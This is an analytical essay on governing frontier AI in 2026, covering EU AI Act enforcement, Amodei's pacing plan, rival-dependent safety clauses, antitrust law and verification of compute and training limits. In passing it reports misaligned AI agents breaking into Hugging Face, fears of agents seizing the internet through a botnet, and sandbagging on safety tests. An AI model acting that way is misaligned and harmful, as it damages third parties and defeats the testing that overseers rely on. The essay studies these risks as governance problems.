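The AI Act binds foreign companies that sell in the EU as well as European ones. All providers of general-purpose models have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data. Those with the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological incidents, and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

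A company that breaks these rules can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For Meta, which had revenue of roughly $200 billion in 2025, the maximum would be about $6 billion. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission can also evaluate models before release and restrict access to the market.

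No competitor can lawfully win customers in Europe by skipping the required safety work. A company that has done this work for Europe also has less reason to skip it elsewhere, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. The effect is weaker if the company can offer Europeans a different product. In 2024, Meta withheld the licence for its Llama 3.2 image-reading models from companies based in the EU.

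The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to help companies comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but the legal duties apply either way. A signatory can show that it complies by following the code, while other companies have to show this by other means and can expect more questions. The Commission also considers a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

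According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta refused. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, saying that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions were overreach.

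xAI accepted the chapter on catastrophic risk and rejected the ones on copyright and transparency. Packaging AI with other subjects helped the Global Digital Compact get through the UN, but a package can also put off a company that would have accepted the safety terms alone. The Commission avoided losing xAI by letting it sign one chapter.

The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included no Chinese companies. The Act still applies to Chinese developers that offer models in Europe, but many have fewer obligations because it exempts openly published models from some of the paperwork unless they are in the highest risk group. DeepSeek trained its V3 model of December 2024 on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text), with 37 billion parameters active for each token. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations,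 a third of the threshold for that group. Newer Chinese models may well exceed it.

Enforcement is also harder against a developer with few sales or staff in Europe. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the company's app disappeared from Italian app stores. Anyone in Italy could still download DeepSeek's model weights and run them. The Act therefore gives Europe much more influence over OpenAI than over DeepSeek.

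### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set of requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluation. The Commission did not name the recipients of that set, but its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

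In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about the year's safety incidents: how many had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A group of campaigners, researchers and members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims, because the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

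Tougher enforcement of the AI Act could provoke Washington. When the European Commission announced that it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. But if the Commission never imposes a fine under the AI Act, companies will learn that they can ignore its questions.

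The Act covers models that companies put on the market, so it would also do little to constrain a developer that kept its best model from customers and used it only to build the next one. Amodei's proposal deals mainly with such internal work.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on developers to slow the growth in their models' capabilities. Amodei's reasons were that companies had begun to use AI to build better AI, which could advance faster than their ability to control it, and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

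His plan has three steps, which don't have to happen in strict order. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they could check training as well as finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones and agree on ways to verify it.

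*AI Pacing Agreements*, by the American law firm Holland & Knight, describes how the second step could work. The companies might agree that once a model can break into software at a certain rate, its developer must pass specified safety checks before going further. They could also limit their computation, the structure of their training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI.

The first step is the only one Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for anyone else. This is a sensible place to start, because restraint in the two-rival game requires trust, which evaluators could provide. But Amodei does not promise in the essay that Anthropic will stop at a given point if OpenAI and Google do, so his plan is closer to an invitation than to a conditional commitment.

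Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, so that American companies can slow down without losing their lead. If China were six months behind and each new generation of American models took an extra 90 days, two generations would use up the whole lead. A larger lead allows more caution, but China has little reason to join a slowdown that is also meant to keep it behind.

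Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would prevent misuse by customers, but not a break-in like July's. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the idea. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, notes that none of the three helped work out the details.

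Altman and Amodei also disagreed about regulation. The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety* reports that three days after the essay, Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said companies would pace themselves safely without regulation. Amodei wanted regulation because it would also bind companies that refused to cooperate. Trump called the fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

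Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse a coordinated slowdown. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he argued that developers already had strong reasons to fix badly behaved models, because consumers would never buy a dangerous product. This is a fair point about harm to a company's own customers, but it is weaker when the harm falls on someone else, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

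In July, more than 1,200 people at frontier companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. It argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, but it did not ask for a pause. Fortune (2026) described the aim as being able to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

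The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* found from their comments that they had agreed on little. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam didn't know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

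The letter did not commit their employers to anything, but it shows that senior staff at four competing companies recognised the same problem.

### When a rival's behaviour loosens a promise

Several companies accept limits in their current safety policies but keep the right to relax them if competitors don't accept limits too.

**How developers' safety policies treat rivals**

| Policy | When the company may relax its limits | What it still promises |
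|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival reaches, or is about to reach, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | To acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Its adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones | No specific conditions |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | To confirm and announce the change, and avoid adding meaningfully to the risk |
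| Anthropic, February 2026 | It has no significant lead over a competitor | To publish risk reports and a safety roadmap |

The case for such clauses is that one company's restraint may achieve little once a rival has released something equally dangerous. If criminals can already get help with a bioweapon from one model, they gain little from a second. The careful company would lose customers and influence while leaving the danger almost unchanged.

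Anthropic's 2026 version dropped the company's earlier pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The 2024 clause gave Anthropic a reason to relax only if a rival was careless, but under the new rule a rival that is close behind is reason enough, however careful it is. If two leading companies both followed this rule, neither would have to pause while they were level, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

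The clauses that depend on a rival's conduct have a different problem, because each company judges that conduct for itself. Suppose three companies promise to keep strict safeguards unless a rival drops its own, and each has a 10% chance per year of wrongly deciding that a particular rival has done so. Each company judges two rivals, which makes six judgments in total. If the errors are independent, then even if nobody cheats, there is a 47% chance that at least one company relaxes its safeguards within a year, which gives the others a real reason to relax theirs.

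If outside evaluators cut the error rate to 1%, the chance would fall to about 6%. OpenAI's promise to confirm that a rival has changed the level of risk has the same purpose, but OpenAI makes that judgment itself.

In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause certain work and other developers should pause related work. All of them would resume only once adequate precautions were in place. A company that would have to pause alone after a failed test has a reason to avoid strict tests, but it loses much less from an honest result if its rivals pause too.

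### Competition law and a joint slowdown

An agreement between AI developers to pace their work could be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to restrain trade unreasonably. Courts condemn some agreements automatically, including those whose only purpose is to limit output. They judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a limit on output, and that a safety argument would then be unlikely to save it.

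The law firm cites a 1978 Supreme Court case about the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. AI developers who agreed to slow down would have to explain why their case was different.

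Lawyers disagree about whether antitrust law would allow AI companies to agree to slow down. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output and favours competition, so the law protects it. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an American consumer group, thinks the companies have put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down, when they could have proposed joint safety procedures and treated slower releases as a consequence. Clubic reports both views.

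The opposite problem arises under European law when companies agree to be no safer than they have to be. Carmakers that had worked together on cleaner exhausts then agreed not to exceed the legal standard, and the European Commission fined them about a billion dollars. Two AI developers could likewise be fined if they agreed that neither would test its models for longer than a month.

**How rivals could coordinate under US law, from least to most risky**

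| Form of coordination | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Obeying a limit that Congress has set | The law itself imposes the restraint |
| Jointly asking Congress for such a limit | Courts protect joint lobbying |
| Sharing technical warnings about attacks | A 2014 government statement on cybersecurity says it is unlikely to raise concerns |
| Joint research or tests, with separate release decisions | Partial legal protection |
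| Choosing independently to match a rival's delay | Legal if there is no agreement |
| Agreeing on a common training limit or release date | High risk of a ban or damages |

Companies take less legal risk by asking for a shared limit set by law than by agreeing on a limit among themselves. Matching a rival's public announcement is also legal, but a company that announces a delay and urges rivals to join takes some legal risk. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission accused the advertising company Valassis of using a public call with investors to invite its main competitor to end a price war, and Valassis settled.

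Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Officials were unenthusiastic, and FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". OpenAI's Chris Lehane saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

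Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects similar views from other officials. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said legitimate safety work needed no exemption because the law didn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet with any developer that had a concern.

Part of the disagreement is about what the companies want to do. Existing law probably lets them warn each other about a new form of cyberattack. The 2014 statement does not settle whether they may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases, the subjects that matter most for Amodei's second step. According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, so those are no help either.

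Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a plan for antitrust problems in advance. A favourable answer would tell them how the department intended to act, but it wouldn't stop a customer from suing. Congress could provide stronger protection, as it did in the Defense Production Act. During the pandemic in 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used that act to let competing suppliers coordinate on medical equipment, with a legal defence against antitrust claims. A similar defence for AI companies could cover only meetings that officials attended and expire after a fixed time.

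The White House Accord may have helped informally, since its six signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* suggests that the accord could effectively serve as the waiver Amodei wanted. The accord could reassure companies that this administration won't prosecute them for meeting, but a president's signature does not change the Sherman Act. The newsletter also reports a lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to improve their products more slowly.

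### Steps taken together since October

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Within hours, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced a similar step for their next flagship model (Deutscher, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*, 2026). Anthropic moved the start from November to January to improve its model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay (InfoCom, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*, 2026).

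These delays are the clearest case so far of two leading rivals slowing down at the same time. Neither company has said that its delay depends on the other's, and nothing obliges Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer to wait.

Amodei also proposed that the law require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic plans to try only 14 days on its own. The gap may roughly show how much more restraint a company will accept when its rivals have to accept it too, though the 14-day wait is also a trial of an untested idea.

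On 3 December, officials met the Accord's six signatories to set dates for carrying it out. The companies agreed to hire external auditors and form internal monitoring teams by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies share these deadlines despite being direct competitors, but the deadlines concern oversight rather than the speed of development.

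Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also continuing with their joint standards authority. They hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Leaving the government out makes the authority quicker to set up, but invites the charge that three leading companies are writing rules for everyone else.

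### The charge of self-interest

Critics say that Amodei and his allies want rules that protect them from competition. *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026), published in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, describes the method as raising rivals' costs. A company volunteers for an expensive safeguard, then asks the government to require it of everyone. The article cites the economist Bruce Yandle's "Bootleggers and Baptists", named for the illegal sellers and preachers who both supported bans on alcohol sales, and says that in this case the preacher and the bootlegger are the same person.

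The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only rich, established companies could afford the new rules, and that developers of open models would suffer most. It also questions the independence of the evaluators, since Anthropic is paying one of them, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the request for an antitrust exemption a pretext for a cartel.

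Anthropic has commercial interests at stake. It was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his first essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to Only Shut Down an AI Model*, adds that it was lobbying for a rule that would let the government shut down a model only if the model was poised to kill more than 50 people.

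Amodei replies that voluntary promises are not enough, because one company that abandons them can endanger the public. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and developers to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they have followed every rule. A company seeking protection would normally avoid asking for either. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports both positions but doubts that required risk reports would have much effect, since a company could write them to satisfy the law without revealing much.

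The charge is stronger against some proposals than others. Suppose an evaluation costs $50 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $100 million. A law that applied only to the most capable models would spare the smaller company until it reached the frontier. A waiting period would probably hurt the leaders most, because they have the best models to use in their own research. Tighter export controls would protect American developers from Chinese competitors whether or not they made anyone safer.

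Private meetings under an antitrust exemption deserve the most suspicion because outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the companies had discussed a dangerous capability or the timing of their next products. Having officials attend and publishing the results would reduce this risk.

A rule can be good even when its supporters stand to gain from it, as with the limits on CFCs that DuPont supported. But governments set those limits, after hearing from scientists who did not work for the company. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine and objects mainly to letting the industry police itself. Amodei also says that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution. Congress could address much of this objection by hearing from smaller developers and then setting the thresholds itself. So far, though, Amodei's proposals have met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic, according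 to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026).

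## Checking compliance without exposing secrets

Two rivals may both want a limit on frontier AI and still fail to agree on one, because each needs evidence that the other is complying. Inspectors who could provide that evidence might also learn how a company trains its models or what an army uses them for. Verification, the process of checking that parties keep an agreement, must therefore reveal enough to detect cheating without leaving the inspected side worse off than it would be with no agreement.

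### Why states refuse inspections

Arms races are expensive, so rivals should prefer to agree on a similar balance of power for less money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why they seldom do. Fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, is not enough on its own, because a government could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. In their mathematical model, if inspections carried no other risk, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

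Inspections can also reveal too much. An inspector looking for banned missiles at a military base also sees how well the base is defended. An agreement needs enough openness to make cheating likely to be detected, but not so much that the inspecting side would gain more by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the agreement. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions.

Coe and Vaynman's starkest example is Iraq. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, which American officials took as a sign that it was hiding weapons. The inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security service that had concealed the programmes, but he lived in the palaces and the same service protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Full access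 might have prevented the 2003 invasion, but Saddam had good reason to think it would help his enemies remove him.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them without anyone's permission. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspections, which Britain resisted partly because they would have revealed how far its stocks of war material had fallen. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

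The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on an arms freeze in 1964 but reached agreement in the later SALT I talks, once satellites could watch missile silos. Satellites were not enough to monitor the smaller, mobile missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. Washington first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. It later devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the designs of permitted missiles. Mikhail Gorbachev had also come to power by then, so better inspections alone may not have been enough to secure the treaty.

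Frontier AI looks difficult by this standard. One data centre may hold a company's model weights, its customers' private data and some military work. The weights give the developer its lead, and an inspector could copy them and carry them out in a pocket, which is impossible with a missile. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspector could help by reporting only whether a state complies, but each side would have to trust that the other hadn't infiltrated the inspector's staff. Much recent research on AI is aimed at replacing that inspector with equipment that both sides can examine.

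### When cheating pays

Suppose a state gains 10 if it breaks a limit undetected and loses 20 if its rival finds out. If *p* is the chance of detection, the state's expected gain from cheating is 10(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 10 − 30*p*, which is negative once *p* exceeds one third. Deterring a state with more to gain requires a higher chance of detection. If a secret training run could bring a decisive lead worth 100 and the loss stayed at 20, that chance would have to exceed 83%.

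The same example shows how a state that never intended to cheat can still refuse inspections. Suppose the agreement is worth 4 to it, and its rival's spies and satellites would detect cheating 20% of the time without inspections. Inspections then have to raise the chance of detection by just over 13 percentage points. If each 10 points added exposes secrets worth 2, the state loses about 2.7 and still prefers the agreement. If each 10 points exposes secrets worth 4, it loses about 5.3 and refuses.

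Detection deters cheating only if a penalty follows. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If governments punished only half the violations they detected, and the cheat kept its gain from the rest, the chance of detection would have to exceed two thirds to deter cheating. If they punished fewer than a third, even certain detection would not deter it.

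Inspectors also have to detect a violation before the gain from it is irreversible. If they have a 10% chance each month of noticing a secret training run, they have a 34% chance of catching one that lasts four months, which is just enough to deter it, but only a 27% chance of catching one that lasts three. Once the developer has finished the model and copied its weights, penalizing the state will not take the model away.

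### Counting chips and finding data centres

Two detailed studies from July 2025 focus on computing power because chips are easier to count than data or algorithms. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, covers activities that use thousands of chips for months. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, also covers smaller and more secret uses. The table also includes tests and incident reports, which a framework might cover.

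**Five subjects for verification**

| Subject | What a party declares | Who checks | What they learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks of advanced chips | Number, type, owner and location | Registry staff and factory inspectors | Whether chips are where their owners say | What the chips compute |
| Large data centres | Sites, equipment and power supply | Rival states by satellite, inspectors on site | How much computing a site can do | The models and data inside |
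| Training runs | Data, code and weights, all encrypted | Devices that both sides have vetted | Whether a run matched its declaration and the rules | The data, code and weights themselves |
| Tests before release | The model and its results | A testing institute or a neutral data centre | Whether the model passed | Weights from the tester, questions from the developer |
| Incident reports | What happened, with logs | The receiving government or outside evaluators | The cause and extent of a known incident | Unreported incidents |

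*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a system that would track each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Only a few companies would have to cooperate, chiefly TSMC, ASML and the three that make the memory these chips need. A secret factory could not produce such chips today. Koopmanschap and Barten consider the system technically sufficient but leave aside the legal and political obstacles.

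Chips already in use are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could account for many of the rest, leaving around a million unexplained, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Their estimate excludes consumer chips, though the best gaming chips are nearly as capable as specialised ones.

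A registry could also help an enemy choose targets. Harack and colleagues expect armed forces to resist declaring the location of every chip, and propose research into sealed, monitored containers that a state could move to undisclosed places. Baker and colleagues are less worried, because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they based their nuclear weapons.

Satellites can find large data centres without the host's permission. A centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, Nvidia chips released in 2022, draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier built by Joshua Clymer that found every centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

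**How visible a data centre is, if nobody tries to hide it**

| Size in H100s | Power | Cooling equipment | Ease of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building this small | Mostly detectable |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Much harder |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | No distinguishing feature |

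A state could make a site harder to detect by disguising it. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the larger ones would be hard to conceal.

How much a hidden site matters depends on where the cap on training is set. Proposed caps cover the whole range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, a hidden centre with 10,000 H100s would reach a cap of 10²⁴ in three days and one of 10²⁵ in a month, but would need eight years to reach one of 10²⁷.

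Inspectors could start visiting declared data centres now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable today, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. A visit would show how many chips a centre has, but very little about what the chips are used for.

### Checking a training run

Suppose a framework bans developers from training models on certain biological data. A developer would have to prove what its chips had done without showing a rival its data, code or weights. Harack and colleagues describe how this could work. Equipment in the developer's data centre produces cryptographic commitments, short strings that fix the exact contents of a file without revealing them. The developer later sends the files, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and still guard. Computers there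 confirm that the files match the commitments, so the developer can't substitute harmless ones. They then check the files against the rules and release only the result.

The computers could also repeat part of the declared training to check whether it produces the same model. To catch runs that the developer left out, inspectors could use power meters to estimate the chips' total work and compare it with the declarations. Small violations would still fall within the margin of error. If the meters were accurate to within 5%, a developer could hide the work of 5,000 chips in a centre with 100,000.

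The recording equipment could be built into the AI chip or separate from it. Some leading chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's data. Baker and colleagues expect skilled attackers to be able to break the current versions. New features would take several years to reach enough chips, and no one can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Beijing could therefore never be sure that an American chip had no secret function.

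Separate devices avoid some of this distrust because older, simpler factories can make them while both sides watch. Harack and colleagues think a focused effort might design, build and install them in as little as several months, although they acknowledge many open questions about the cost and difficulty at scale. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world instead of monitoring every chip.

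Harack and colleagues concluded that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing in 2025 but could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner. Baker and colleagues similarly warn that a determined state could probably evade both kinds of device until research progresses substantially. Both timetables are informed guesses, because nobody had built or tested many of the technologies when the two groups wrote.

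Whistleblowers, staff interviews and espionage need much less preparation. Baker and colleagues say each could be used to check every part of an agreement, but how effective they would be is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A frontier training run involves a large staff, so it would be easier to expose than a military project with a small, carefully chosen team.

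### Tests and incident reports

When a model is tested before release, the developer doesn't want the testers to copy it, and the testers don't want the developer to see the questions and train the model to pass. Confidential computing could keep both the model and the questions secret and reveal only whether the model passed. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

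A developer could still cheat by submitting a safer model than the one it sells, so inspectors would need to match the tested weights to the released product. The model may also perform below its ability, a problem known as sandbagging, which Harack and colleagues list as unsolved. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the UN's Scientific Advisory Board includes proper safety testing among the claims that verification should cover. But even a proper test may measure the wrong thing, since a model that scores below the permitted level on questions about viruses could still help someone make a toxin.

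Incident reports have the opposite weakness from tests. A government can examine the logs behind a report it receives, but if no report arrives, it can't tell whether its rival had no accidents or hid one. Harack and colleagues note that proving something exists is generally much easier than proving it doesn't. The channel planned by Washington and Beijing would therefore depend on victims, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to reveal what a report had left out.

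Baker and colleagues suggest a rule for violations that could also apply to incidents. They expect a cloud company or host government to learn of a violation before foreign inspectors do, so its failure to report one could count as evidence of complicity. This would encourage prompt reports, but it could also lead one government to accuse another that had only failed to notice the violation. Developers could make their reports more credible by producing cryptographic commitments to their logs as they go, so that no one could secretly rewrite the logs after an incident.

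Harack and colleagues judge that states can already verify an agreement to share knowledge of AI risks, as long as the sender accepts that the recipient might misuse that knowledge. They rate a system for detecting and responding to emergencies in AI computing as impossible to verify today and "maybe" possible to verify after five years of work.

### Why checks on chips weaken over time

As better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a model, inspectors have to find smaller data centres. If training a dangerous model took 80,000 H100s today and the requirement halved every year, it would take 10,000 after three years and 1,250 after six. The smallest centre that satellites reliably find has about 10,000. Governments could lower the size threshold for inspection, but they would then have far more buildings to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of between 335 and 1,325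 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably can't permanently prevent a given capability from spreading, but could give governments time to understand the newest models and prepare defences before others catch up. They suggest that states could gain more time by limiting chip production and large AI research experiments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how to check compliance with such research limits, and warns that studies of this kind could also help those trying to evade them.

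Developers can also split a training run across many sites. A hundred centres with 1,000 chips each have as much computing power as one with 100,000, and none would stand out from above. Google has already trained a Gemini model across several data centres. To be cautious, Harack and colleagues assume that all developers will be able to do this with little loss of efficiency.

Random checks could help inside declared centres. If a developer split a run into 1,000 small jobs and inspectors examined 1% of all jobs, they would almost certainly examine at least one of them. The inspectors would still have to recognise it as part of a larger run, and random checks would not cover undeclared sites.

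Openly released models are hard to monitor after training has finished. Harack and colleagues estimate that someone with widely available hardware can make small changes to a large open model and run it on a modest scale for only thousands of dollars. A registry of data-centre chips would not record this, so a framework that relied on monitoring those chips would have to complete its tests before the developer published the weights.

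### Does verification have to come first?

Scher (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, says that agreements about such a high-stakes technology need verification. Harack and colleagues support this view with two precedents. States did not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had worked out how to verify it, which took decades. They accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification system, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. The Soviet Union then violated it with a huge secret weapons programme. Governments that expect AI to shape the military balance have good reason to avoid the same risk.

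Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that the two sides have to be open in principle to an agreement before anyone can seriously work out how to enforce it. The INF talks fit this view. American and Soviet negotiators were still debating inspections at the end, after they had settled the limits on missiles. They could design a sensor for one type of missile only because they knew which type they meant to ban.

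Willingness to cooperate can also appear suddenly. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman argues in her later book that political uncertainty, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible. Such an opportunity may not last long enough for engineers to invent a verification system from scratch. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, presents new verification tools as a way to make rules credible without exposing secrets.

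The dispute is easier to resolve for particular rules than for AI as a whole. If a state gained only 2 by hiding an incident and still lost 20 when its rival found out, a 10% chance of detection would deter it. Governments could therefore accept a rule on reporting incidents now and improve the checks later. A cap on training would need stronger checks from the start, because a secret violation might bring the decisive lead that required an 83% chance of detection in the earlier example. Governments should not be expected to accept such a cap if satellites and whistleblowers are the only checks.

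Waiting for a deal before starting the technical work would also delay verification. Harack and colleagues estimate that serious installation work would have to begin at least a year, and perhaps a few years, before full-scale verification of rules on AI computing. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a cap before starting that work, they would have to trust each other until then. They could instead build and test the equipment together before either accepts a limit, using models that are already public so that a failure would expose no secrets.

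## What current proposals offer hold-outs, and in what order

Reliable checks would make an agreement safer to join, but a hold-out also needs a reason to join. In the ten-state example, a state joins once the rewards for members and the penalties for outsiders make up for what it loses by complying. Proposals for frontier AI include rewards such as chips and access to models, and penalties that range from trade limits to attacks on data centres. The giver can withdraw many of these rewards, which gives the receiver a reason to keep complying but also a reason not to depend on them.

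### Chips

The most direct bargain would be advanced chips in exchange for restraint, but the United States has sold chips to China on other terms. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The buyers did not have to promise to test their models or limit their training.

In November 2026 the H200 was still the most advanced processor Chinese companies could buy under an export licence, TechRadar reported, but Bessent said they had ordered few as they tried to build their own chips. He thought they were "probably many years behind".

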